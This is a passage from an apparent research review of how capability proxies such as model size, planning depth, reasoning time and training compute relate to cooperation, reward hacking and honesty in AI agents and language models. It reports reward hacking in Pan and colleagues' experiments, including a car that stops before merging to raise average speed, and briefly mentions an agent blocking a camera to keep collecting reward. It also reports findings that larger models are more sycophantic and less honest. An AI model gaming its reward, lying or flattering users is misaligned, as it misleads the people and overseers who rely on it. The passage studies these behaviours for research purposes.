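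In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), agents with reputations also cooperated much more as the discount factor rose, while a higher learning rate reduced cooperation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes an experiment in which raising the discount factor enlarged clusters of cooperators until all the agents cooperated. But in *MONA* (2025), a small agent whose training took later rewards into account learned to block a camera and collect a reward repeatedly, while an agent trained only on immediate rewards and approval did not.

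Most of these results make sense if a high discount factor favors whichever behavior brings later rewards. Cooperation leads to future cooperation or a better environment in Geng and colleagues' games, while an attack in Gathering gives the agent time alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues' agents also saw only the current image, with no record of earlier moves, so they could not easily reward a partner for past restraint. The discount factor alone is therefore not enough to predict whether an agent will defect, and Wolfpack shows that even the timing of the rewards may not be enough.

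Leibo and colleagues also varied a third setting, the store of past experience, which held either 100,000 or 1 million recorded steps. They suggest that more experience of the opponent helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps it aim. In Wolfpack, more experience gives the wolves more chances to learn to coordinate. Geng and colleagues found that agents escaped from mutual defection faster with smaller batches of experience. This does not contradict the earlier result, because Leibo and colleagues changed how much old experience the agent could draw on, while Geng and colleagues changed how many new interactions were averaged in each update. A smaller batch makes learning noisier.

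### Agents trained on a flawed reward

In Gathering and Wolfpack, conflict arises because two agents pursue separate rewards. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies reward hacking, in which a flawed reward lets an agent score well without doing the intended task. Each agent learned from a training reward, while the researchers separately recorded a true reward that represented what a designer would want.

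"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" used four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated pandemic, a simulated diabetes patient who needs insulin, and the Atari game Riverraid. It included nine pairs of training and true rewards across these environments. Some training rewards gave the wrong weight to a relevant quantity, and others replaced it with a related one. One measured traffic on only part of the road.

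In one traffic environment, the agent drives a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward favors short commutes, while the training reward favors a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, but those with larger networks learned to stop before the merge, because merging slows down the many cars already on the highway. Suppose merging would leave 21 cars traveling at 15 meters per second. If the merging car stops instead and the other 20 travel at 20 meters per second, the average speed rises to about 19, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

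Average speed is still a sensible measure under ordinary conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that higher speeds go with shorter commutes when the controlled cars drive much as people do. This correlation no longer holds when an agent optimizes speed and creates traffic conditions that ordinary drivers would not.

In the pandemic environment, the agent decides how strict social distancing rules are. The true reward covers health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions, but one of the training rewards leaves out the political cost. An agent trained on that reward keeps strict lockdowns in place even when infections are low, according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025).

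Pan and colleagues used four capability proxies:

| Capability proxy | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | The number of parameters, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 | Larger networks often earned more training reward and less true reward |
| Fineness of actions | How coarsely they rounded the acceleration that the traffic agent chose | Finer control left training reward about the same and lowered true reward |
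| Accuracy of observation | The share of the simulated population tested for infection | More testing had no clear effect on training reward and tended to lower true reward |
| Training time | The number of training steps in the Atari game | Both rewards rose at first, then true reward fell |

The true reward dropped in five of the nine pairs, suddenly in four of them, as the agent's behavior changed. In the merging example, the car either joins the highway or stops, so a gradual decline is unlikely. A researcher who tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of the drop. These sudden drops are better evidence of a threshold than Amin's change of direction in truthfulness, because the environment and the two rewards stay the same on both sides of the drop.

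Later studies have used these environments mainly to test remedies. Laidlaw and colleagues count a result as reward hacking only if the true reward falls below that of a reasonable starting policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. Results in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes environments all met this stricter standard. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) used largely the same environments, with one fixed network design for each, such as four layers of 512 units for traffic. These studies confirm that agents can exploit the flawed rewards, but they do not retest the effect of network size. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly replicated the network-size results of Leibo and colleagues or Pan and colleagues.

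### Which settings count as capability

In both experiments, larger networks sometimes learned a strategy that smaller ones did not. Whether that made behavior worse depended largely on the situation the researchers had built. Pan and colleagues designed flawed rewards to study how agents exploit them, but the true reward did not drop in four of the nine pairs. Leibo and colleagues' agents had no flawed reward to exploit, and larger networks cooperated more in one game and less in the other.

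The merging example also complicates the idea that capacity favors whichever behavior is harder to learn. Stopping a car is easier than merging smoothly into traffic, yet the agents with larger networks stopped. The hard part may be discovering that a stopped car raises the average speed of all the others. If so, "harder to learn" has to include behavior that is easy to carry out but hard to discover. This extension is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to refute unless researchers measure difficulty before they look at the effect of size.

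Pan and colleagues warn that larger models are not always more capable. A larger network can represent more strategies, but training may not find the best of them. Training reward can be used to check this, since an agent that earns more of it has become better at what it was trained to do. By this test, model size was often a reasonable measure of capability in their experiments. Finer actions and more accurate observations were less convincing measures, because the training reward barely changed while the true reward fell.

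This check is harder to apply in Gathering. Two large networks may tag each other so often that both collect fewer apples than two small ones would, even if a large network would beat a small one. Testing each network against the same fixed opponents would be a fairer measure. Leibo and colleagues plotted defection for the two network sizes, which does not show whether the larger network was better at earning reward.

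Finer control is still a form of capability in the sense that it gives an agent more options. If the coarse steps are all multiples of the fine ones, an agent with fine control can do everything that an agent with coarse control can. Similarly, a better sensor gives an agent more information, which it can ignore. Neither change guarantees that the agent will learn to use it well.

Longer training usually makes an agent more skilled, but it also gives the agent more time to adapt to the training reward. When that reward is flawed, the two effects are hard to separate. An agent trained for longer on a correct reward would also gain skill, without the same pressure to exploit a flaw. Comparing it with the agent trained on the flawed reward would show how much of the harm came from that reward.

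The discount factor changes which outcomes the agent prefers, rather than its capability in this sense, so two agents with identical skills can have different best strategies. An agent that ignores the distant future may be able to tag its opponent and still have no reason to. Leibo and colleagues' result for the discount factor is therefore better evidence about goals than about capability. The store of experience changes what the agent can learn from, but not its goal or the size of its network.

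Other training settings can change cooperation as much as these do. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) had 900 agents play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors, using one shared network with 96 hidden units. The more the agents explored by trying random moves early in training, the less they cooperated afterwards, although the network's size stayed the same. When the agents were split into ten groups, each with its own network of that size, cooperation started from a much lower level but held up better under heavy exploration. The population then had ten times as many parameters, but each network learned from only a tenth of the agents.

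Weng and Lee also gave the agents signals for the current level of exploration and the progress of training. The two signals together made cooperation more robust, while either one alone helped only at some levels of exploration. Better information tended to make the outcome worse in Pan and colleagues' pandemic environment, where the agents used it to pursue a reward that left out part of what mattered.

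## Planning depth and reasoning time

Network size and the discount factor affect what an agent learns during training. Some agents also search ahead before each move, predicting what would follow from each option and choosing the one with the best predicted result. Researchers can change how far ahead such an agent searches, called its planning depth, without retraining it. Reasoning time is a rough equivalent for language models. Increasing either often improves performance on difficult tasks, so researchers use both as proxies for capability.

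### A partner who reacts

In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The agent's partner plays tit-for-tat, copying the agent's previous move. The agent cooperated in the last round, so its partner will cooperate in this one.

An agent that plans one step compares 5 points for defecting with 3 for cooperating, and defects. An agent that plans two steps compares four plans:

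| Plan | This round | Next round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Cooperate twice | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Defect twice | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Defect, then cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The best plan starts with cooperation and ends with defection. But an agent that makes a new plan every round never reaches the defection. After cooperating, it faces the same choice and cooperates again, so it earns 3 points in every round. The one-step planner earns 5 points once and 1 point in every round after that.

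Planning two steps also lets the agent restore cooperation after a defection. If the partner is about to defect, cooperating now and defecting on the next move earns 0 + 5 = 5 points, while defecting twice earns 2.

When the partner's moves do not depend on the agent's, the agent defects however far ahead it plans. Defecting earns it 2 more points than cooperating in rounds where the partner cooperates and 1 more where the partner defects, and does not reduce its points in later rounds.

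Even against tit-for-tat, the advantage of cooperating first shrinks from 2 points to 1 when the planning depth reaches three steps, and it stays at 1 for greater depths. With three steps, the best plan that starts with cooperation earns 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 points. The best plan that starts with defection earns 5 + 0 + 5 = 10, because the agent cooperates in the second round and defects again in the third.

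Planning depth is also hard to separate from patience. If a two-step planner multiplies the next round's payoff by a discount factor γ, it cooperates only when 3 + 5γ > 5 + γ, which means γ > 1/2. Below that, it acts exactly like a one-step planner. Increasing planning depth therefore changes which rewards count, as increasing the discount factor does in Gathering, and not just how skillfully the agent pursues them.

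### Simulated planners

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tested planning depth with the same payoffs. In the theory of active inference, agents choose actions that they expect to bring preferred outcomes and reduce uncertainty. Here the preferred outcomes are points. The agent gives its own points a weight of 1 − λ and its partner's a weight of λ. It considers every sequence of moves up to its planning depth, predicts the partner's replies, and adds up the results. It then picks a sequence at random, with better ones more likely.

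With λ = 0.3, increasing the depth from 1 to 2 raised the agent's rate of cooperation with tit-for-tat from 0.470 to 0.947. Its average payoff rose from about 2.4 to 2.9 points per round. Tit-for-tat was the only fixed partner for which depth made a large difference, and the only one that the agent expected to respond strongly. The agent predicted that tit-for-tat was about 99 percentage points more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperated than after the agent defected. For the other partners, the predicted difference was at most 8 percentage points.

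The one-step agent cooperated almost half the time, unlike the one-step planner in the worked example, which never does, because the agent puts weight λ on its partner's points. If the partner will cooperate with probability p, the weighted advantage of cooperating now is 5λ − p − 1, which equals 0.5 − p when λ = 0.3. The agent therefore tends to exploit a partner it expects to cooperate and to cooperate with one it expects to defect. Against tit-for-tat, it would switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting.

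Because this agent already cared somewhat about its partner, the experiment does not show that foresight alone can make a selfish agent cooperate. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) provides better evidence, because its agents value only their own payoffs and learn from experience how the partner reacts. Against tit-for-tat, the rate of mutual cooperation was 0.00 at planning depth 1 and between 0.86 and 0.96 at depth 3, depending on how often the agent updated its model of the partner. Depths of 5 and 10 brought no further improvement.

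The results were different when two of these adaptive agents played each other. Albarracin and colleagues paired a deeper planner with a one-step planner that had the same λ. Increasing the first agent's depth from 1 to 3 lowered mutual cooperation from 0.195 to 0.141 at λ = 0.3, and from 0.529 to 0.461 at λ = 0.4. From λ = 0.5 upward, the extra depth made almost no difference. These agents barely responded to each other's previous moves, so cooperating in one round gained them little in later rounds. The decline was larger in a simpler version where agents did not learn about their partners. In that version, mutual cooperation at λ = 0.3 fell from 0.78 at depth 1 to 0.56 at depth 4.

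When Mahadew and Shock's agents played copies of themselves without noise, mutual cooperation was at least 0.92 at every planning depth. Even the one-step planners cooperated, although they always exploited tit-for-tat. This is possibly because two identical learners often make the same move, so each may learn to expect the other to cooperate when it does.

Mahadew and Shock also added noise that sometimes flipped a player's intended move. With 5% noise, agents that often updated their models and took every defection as intended cooperated less as planning depth increased. Their rate of mutual cooperation was 0.42 at depth 1, 0.17 at depth 3 and 0.03 at depth 10. Agents that rarely updated their models and allowed for accidental defections had a rate of 0.82 at every depth. How an agent interprets its partner's behavior can therefore determine whether depth affects cooperation.

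Mahadew and Shock suggest why deeper planning could hurt under noise. If a partner intends to cooperate in any one round with probability p, it intends to cooperate throughout h rounds with probability p^h. Their agents estimated p as 0.907 at 10% noise, which gives 0.61 over five rounds and 0.38 over ten. According to their theory, cooperation should collapse once this probability falls below one half. But the collapse did not appear when they searched for good settings. Among agents that allowed for accidents and updated infrequently, the rate of mutual cooperation was 0.74 at both depth 5 and depth 10. However, the estimate of p comes from agents with depth 5, and deeper planners may have learned a different value.

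The way an agent adds up payoffs can also create a false effect of depth. Some programs divide a plan's total by the number of rounds. This leaves the ranking of plans unchanged but shrinks the differences between their scores, so an agent that chooses partly at random becomes more random as depth increases. Suppose an agent picks the better of two moves 88% of the time at depth 1. With this division, it would pick that move only 73% of the time at depth 2, even if looking ahead gave it no new information. Albarracin and colleagues avoid the problem by using the undivided total.

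### Lookahead in markets and traffic

*On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta, 2018) derives mathematically what happens when every player looks ahead. Each player in the model predicts how the others will respond to a move, but assumes that the others will look less far ahead.

One of their examples is Cournot competition, in which two firms choose how much of the same product to make. The firms produce q and r, the price is 1 − q − r, and production costs are zero. A firm that considers only its current profit, q(1 − q − r), does best by producing (1 − r)/2. If both firms do this, each produces 1/3.

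A firm that looks two steps ahead also counts its profit after the rival has responded. It expects the rival to produce (1 − q)/2, so it maximizes

q(1 − q − r) + q(1 − q)/2

The best choice is now q = 1/2 − r/3. When both firms reason this way, each produces 3/8, which is 12.5% more than before. Each firm expands because it expects its rival to cut back, but both expand. Profit per firm falls from about 0.111 to 0.094, while the combined benefit to firms and buyers rises by 5.5%. Whether foresight made the outcome worse therefore depends on whose interests the researcher counts. Output is highest at depth 2, and with unlimited foresight it is 10.9% above the one-step level.

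In congestion games, players choose routes through a network, and each road gets slower as more players use it. Mirrokni and colleagues assume that the delay on a road increases linearly with traffic, and prove that if every player looks two steps ahead and no one wants to switch routes, total delay is at most (1 + √5)², or about 10.5, times the lowest possible. There is also a fixed limit for one-step planners. Both limits apply to the worst case, so they do not show whether looking ahead would speed up or slow down ordinary traffic.

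Foresight can also make outcomes arbitrarily worse. Mirrokni and colleagues construct a two-player game in which the total value can be arbitrarily large if both players choose the best action. A two-step player, which considers only its own payoff after the other's reply, expects 5 points from this action and 6 from an inferior one. Both players therefore choose the inferior action, for a total value of 12. One-step players in games of this class always achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best total. In auctions for online advertising, by contrast, one-step bidding can produce arbitrarily poor results, while two-step bidding can't.

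### How much of a model's error is random

A language model's reasoning does not have a fixed planning depth. The model may use the extra text to consider later consequences, but it may also check a calculation or repeat itself. To measure how erratic a model's mistakes are, Hägele and colleagues asked it the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

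Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0. If its answers scatter but are right on average, its incoherence is 1. Because incoherence is a share, it can rise while a model becomes less erratic, as in this invented example:

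| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Incoherence | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The larger model has half the variance of the smaller one and a quarter of the bias², so a greater share of its remaining error is random. Someone using the larger model would see fewer mistakes, both random and systematic.

Under the formula for coding tasks, a model's incoherence on a single test equals its pass rate. If the model's code passes the test in a share r of attempts, the error is 1 − r, bias² is (1 − r)², and variance is r(1 − r), so variance divided by error is r. A better model is therefore automatically more incoherent on that test. Over many tests, incoherence can rise or fall as models improve, because tests that a model always passes add nothing to bias² or variance.

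The same arithmetic applies to misbehavior. A model that deletes a user's files in 10% of runs would have an incoherence of 0.9, while one that deletes them in 60% of runs would have an incoherence of 0.4. High incoherence can therefore occur with either rare or fairly common harm, so a study of misbehavior should also report the total rate of misbehavior.

Hägele and colleagues' results depend on which capability proxy they used, and sometimes on how they varied it:

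| Capability proxy | Comparison | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Easy general-knowledge questions | Fell |
| Model size | The hardest general-knowledge questions | Stayed level or rose, except in Llama 3 |
| Model size | Small networks trained on an optimization task | Rose |
| Reasoning time | Questions that usually led to longer reasoning | Rose |
| Reasoning time | Longer and shorter attempts at the same question | Higher in the longer attempts |
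| Reasoning time | A larger reasoning budget | Fell slightly, except in Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Human judgment | Entities that people ranked as more intelligent | Ranked as more incoherent |

Whether incoherence rose or fell with model size depended on the difficulty of the questions. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and bias fell at a similar rate throughout. Variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions, so incoherence rose there, though the rise was noisy. In the small trained networks, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, bias also fell faster than variance as size increased. These networks always gave the same output for the same input, so their variance came from different starting points in the task, not from repeated attempts at the same input.

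The human rankings are only loosely related to the other results. Five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single consistent goal could explain their behavior. These rankings show what a few people believe about intelligence and coherence. An organization can also pursue several goals, and so rank low on coherence, without making random errors.

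### Long reasoning and difficult questions

Incoherence was higher when models chose to reason for longer, but usually a little lower when researchers gave them a larger reasoning budget.

Difficulty explains part of this, because the questions with the longest reasoning are also the hardest. Difficulty ratings by human experts may not be enough to correct for it. Average reasoning time was similar across the three hardest categories in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but different models tended to spend longer on the same questions. This suggests that the models share difficulties that the ratings don't capture.

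To control for differences between questions, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Incoherence was still much higher in the longer half, while accuracy was almost the same. On coding tasks, they found a similar difference between attempts with more and fewer actions.

This comparison holds the question fixed but does not control for why one attempt became longer than another. A model may make an early mistake and write more while trying to recover from it. The mistake would then cause both the longer text and the unusual answer. Stopping the model sooner might not help, and could leave the mistake uncorrected.

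Changing the reasoning budget is a better test of what extra reasoning time does. Hägele and colleagues used the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's models and budgets of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4. Larger budgets improved accuracy on the science questions. They may have reduced incoherence by giving models more opportunity to find and correct errors, but the companies do not disclose how these settings work. A larger budget also allows longer reasoning but does not guarantee it.

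Making a model reason for longer does not always help. Hägele and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning made performance worse, including *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, by Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025). They also cite Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), who inserted extra tokens to make models continue reasoning and found that the outputs became more variable. The effect of reasoning time may therefore depend on the task and on how the reasoning is extended.

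### Reasoning models in cooperation games

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before it answers. Several studies have compared such models with ordinary ones in games where individual and group interests conflict.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a public goods game with four players. Each player either keeps its points or contributes them to a pool, which the game doubles and divides equally. If each player starts with 100 points, a contribution of 100 becomes 200 and returns 50 to each player, so contributing leaves a player 50 points worse off than keeping the points, whatever the others do. But if all four contribute, each finishes with 200 points, compared with 100 if none do.

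Li and Shirado ran 100 single-round trials for each model:

| Models compared | Contributions without reasoning | Contributions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

Reasoning models contributed less in all four comparisons. However, the first three pairs compare different models, which may have been trained differently. That could matter a great deal, because even the models without reasoning ranged from 23 to 100 contributions. The gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash is about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

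Only the Claude comparison tests the same model with reasoning on and off, and it shows the smallest percentage decline. Reasoning had a clearer effect on Claude in another game, where the model decided how much of its money to give to a passive partner. With reasoning on, the average share it gave fell from 41% to 32%.

Li and Shirado also varied how much GPT-4o reasoned by having it break the decision into steps. Its contribution rate fell from 0.96 with no added steps to 0.33 with 15, and most of the drop occurred by five or six steps. The added text also introduced new considerations. In one trial, GPT-4o's own list of steps ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", so the content of the reasoning may matter more than its length.

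Mutual restraint pays off more visibly in a repeated game. In Li and Shirado's ten-round game, groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932 points and groups of four o1 players averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions, but the group as a whole earned less. The o1 players contributed more often when grouped with GPT-4o, so they were not following a fixed rule to defect.

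*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game with seven players and 15 rounds. In each round, players chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not, then contributed up to 20 tokens. Ordinary models contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini contributed 5.4 and o1-preview 9.2. The researchers conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate.

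But they also tested o3-mini at three reasoning settings, and its contributions rose with more reasoning:

| o3-mini's reasoning setting | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.28 | 43.71 |
| Medium | 11.07 | 41.47 |
| High | 12.57 | 36.95 |

The comparison between models and the comparison within one model therefore give opposite results. More reasoning made o3-mini more cooperative as measured by contributions, but it lowered what the group earned. In this game, a player earns 40 tokens if nobody contributes and 52 if everyone contributes everything. With an average contribution of 12.57 and no punishment, players would earn about 47.5 tokens on average. The actual payoff was more than 10 tokens lower, probably because of punishment, since each punishment costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Contributions also varied more at the high setting,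 where about 66% of players contributed at least 15 tokens and 30% contributed 5 or fewer.

Other experiments suggest that reasoning makes models respond more strongly to their partner's behavior. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models mostly ended up in mutual defection with partners who tried to exploit them, but reached mutual cooperation with generous partners more consistently than ordinary models did. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) also found that newer reasoning models gave more weight to a partner's strategy.

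That study checked whether models understood the rules by having them play a harmony game, in which cooperation is the better choice for each player whatever the other does. The reasoning models always cooperated, while the ordinary ones did not. Misunderstanding may therefore explain some of the difference between the two kinds of model in other games. An ordinary model that contributes in a public goods game might be generous, or it might not have worked out that contributing reduces its own points.

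A model can also reason at length without planning far ahead. *SODE* reports that reasoning models often calculated the expected payoff of a single turn and then defected, even though this was a poor choice in the repeated game. Despite their longer reasoning, they made the same mistake as a one-step planner facing tit-for-tat. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that o3 bargained over information in a task where sharing it had no downside.

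### Separating reasoning time from training

Comparing models such as GPT-4o and o1 can't isolate the effect of reasoning time. Training a model to reason changes its parameters, which may affect the answers it favors as well as how much it writes. For instance, a model rewarded for solving mathematics problems might learn to treat a social dilemma as a problem with a single correct answer. It could then defect even when it has little time to reason.

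Changing the reasoning setting within one model removes this confound, and the results so far are mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated somewhat less with reasoning on, while o3-mini contributed more at higher settings. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested Gemini at four levels of reasoning effort in a prisoner's dilemma, after telling it how similar its partner was. The pattern of cooperation was largely the same at every level, but the change between defection and cooperation was more gradual at low effort and very sharp at high effort. At the lowest level, the researchers also changed the prompt to ask only for a decision, so that condition differed in more than reasoning time.

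Removing reasoning can also make behavior less stable. *The Memory Curse* (2026) ran social dilemmas with and without explicit reasoning and found that results varied much more between repeated runs without reasoning. In one game, gpt-oss-20b without reasoning cooperated 30.5% of the time when it could see the last 40 rounds, with a standard deviation of 27.6 percentage points across three runs. Researchers comparing only a few such runs could easily mistake this instability for a change in average propensity.

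Even a clean comparison of reasoning settings measures the effect of reasoning time only in a model that has already had reasoning training. To separate the effect of reasoning time from that of training, researchers could take two copies of one base model, give only one of them reasoning training, and keep the rest of post-training as similar as possible. They would then test both copies with and without written reasoning. If the reasoning-trained copy defected more even without written reasoning, training would be responsible. If both copies defected more only when they wrote out their reasoning, reasoning time would be the better explanation. None of these cooperation studies tests all four combinations from a shared base model.

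## Training compute and combined benchmark scores

When researchers change the planning depth or reasoning time of one system, most of the system stays the same. But many studies compare dozens of models from competing developers, so they need a measure of capability that applies to all of them. Parameter counts are a poor choice because companies often keep them secret and a small new model can outperform a large old one. Researchers have mostly used training compute or a single score calculated from many benchmarks.

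### Turning many benchmarks into one number

The usual calculation starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher standardizes each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a benchmark with widely spread results does not dominate. Each model is now a point in a space with one dimension per benchmark. The first principal component is the direction in which these points spread out most, and a model's combined score is its position along that direction:

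combined score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + ... + w_b z_b

Here z₁ to z_b are the model's standardized results on b benchmarks. The weights w₁ to w_b describe the direction, and their squares add up to 1. This invented example has three models and two benchmarks:

| Model | Knowledge test | Mathematics test | Standardized results | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | −1.22 and −1.41 | −1.87 |
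| B | 60% | 40% | 0 and 0.71 | 0.50 |
| C | 80% | 40% | 1.22 and 0.71 | 1.37 |

When scores on two benchmarks tend to rise together, both weights are about 0.71. In this example, the combined score accounts for 93% of the variance in the standardized table. The remaining 7% comes from models being better at one subject than their overall level would suggest.

With more benchmarks, those whose results correlate more strongly with the rest get larger weights. The score so depends on which benchmarks the researcher includes, and a table of mostly mathematics tests would produce something close to a mathematics score. The score also depends on which models are in the sample, because zero is the sample's average.

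Researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation to compare such a score with behavior. They rank the models on each measure and calculate how well the two orders agree. The correlation ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If five models have the same order on both measures except that the top two trade places, the correlation is 0.9.

Ranks are useful here because the distances between capability scores have no natural meaning. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, a small step in a benchmark score can reflect a large step in capability, or the reverse. But a rank correlation doesn't measure how much behavior changes, so it can be close to −1 even if the most capable model misbehaves only slightly more often than the least capable one.

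### Two proxies for the same models

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured capability by both training compute and a combined benchmark score, for largely the same models. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks mainly track capability, because they were concerned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They tested 26 chat models (models post-trained for conversation) and calculated the combined score from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language understanding. The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variance. For 21 of the models, they also had training compute figures, which they took from published estimates or calculated as six operations per parameter per training token.

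They then calculated rank correlations with a range of safety benchmarks, scored so that higher means safer. A negative correlation means that more capable models behaved worse.

| Benchmark | Safer behavior | Correlation with combined score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
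| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not relying on stereotypes when the text leaves the answer open | −37.3% | −17.5% |

The result for sycophancy does not depend on which proxy for capability is used. Ren and colleagues also found a correlation of −65.6% with the combined score in a separate set of base models, so the result barely depends on post-training. This supports the original finding that larger models more often repeat the user's opinion, at least for this kind of question.

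The correlations for MACHIAVELLI and BBQ are much weaker with compute than with the combined score. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% in absolute value as low, and MACHIAVELLI's is low by that standard with compute but not with the combined score. But the samples are small. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for MACHIAVELLI runs from about −75% to −13% with the combined score and from −67% to +15% with compute. These intervals overlap so much that the two proxies for capability may not really disagree. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because models from the same family are not independent observations.

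The two columns also cover different models, because five models have no compute estimate. Recalculating the first column for only the 21 models that have one would show whether the gap comes from the proxy or from the missing models.

The columns are not two independent tests, even where they agree. Developers generally use more compute to get better benchmark results, so both proxies put the models in a similar order. Anything else that differs between older models trained with less compute and newer ones trained with more will affect both correlations. Kearns's finding that the dominant factor in benchmark results largely tracks the number of parameters suggests the same problem.

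The TruthfulQA result also holds in base models. Ren and colleagues used the same version of the benchmark as Amin and found a 69.7% correlation between its scores and capability across 27 base models. This is compatible with the decline that Amin found within the Pythia family, because a trend across families can be the opposite of the trend within each one.

### When the safety measure contains capability

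ETHICS mainly tests moral knowledge, so its high correlation with capability is unsurprising. A model may recognize that an action is wrong and still take it. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that scores on benchmarks of ethical knowledge tend to correlate with capability while scores on benchmarks of behavior may not, but they advise checking the correlation each time instead of relying on this distinction.

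Their results for calibration show why. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Root mean square calibration error, which measures only this match, had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy across language models. The Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 95.5%.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. Suppose one model is 90% confident on every yes-or-no question and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. Using the Brier score to compare models' calibration would make calibration appear to improve with capability, when much of the improvement would be higher accuracy.

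### Newer models

The models Ren and colleagues studied are now old. Among the examples they list, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B have the highest combined scores. Both were released in April 2024, before developers began selling models trained to reason at length. The correlations may not hold for current systems, whose developers have had years to train against known problems such as sycophancy.

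*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) includes somewhat newer models and uses training compute as its proxy for capability. It compares a model's answers when the prompt gives it a reason to lie with its answers when the prompt is neutral. Across 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families, those trained with more compute tended to be more factually accurate but less honest. The rank correlation with training compute was 87.3% for factual accuracy and −59.9% for honesty.

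This is better evidence about lying than TruthfulQA provides, because it distinguishes lying from not knowing the answer. But it still compares models from five developers, and a model with no stable answer to the neutral question has no definite answer to contradict. *The MASK Benchmark* attributes high honesty scores largely to design decisions and fine-tuning, which compute does not measure.

### What training compute leaves out

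Unlike a combined score, training compute does not depend on a choice of benchmarks, and it is not inflated when test questions appear in the training data. But compute figures are often unavailable. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, notes that they are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Researchers then have to rely on outside estimates, and random errors in these estimates tend to make a trend look flatter than it is.

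Many published compute figures also cover only the main stage of training, so they omit reinforcement learning even when it takes a substantial share of the total. Figures for a distilled model normally exclude the compute used to train its teacher, which makes the student look unusually capable for its compute.

In a sample that spans several years, a newer model can be more capable than an older one trained with more compute, because it benefits from better algorithms and data. Ranking the two by compute then puts them in the wrong order.

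Training compute is also the same for every reasoning setting of a model, because the extra reasoning takes place after training. Researchers can use a combined benchmark score to compare settings if they test each one separately.

These problems also affect the European Union's legal threshold of 10^25 operations. Before a model is tested, regulators can use the threshold to identify whether it may need closer examination, but being above or below the threshold does not indicate how the model will behave.

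### Persuasion with post-training held constant

Researchers can separate the effect of compute from that of post-training by giving base models of many sizes the same post-training. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used this method in one of the largest experiments on AI persuasion.

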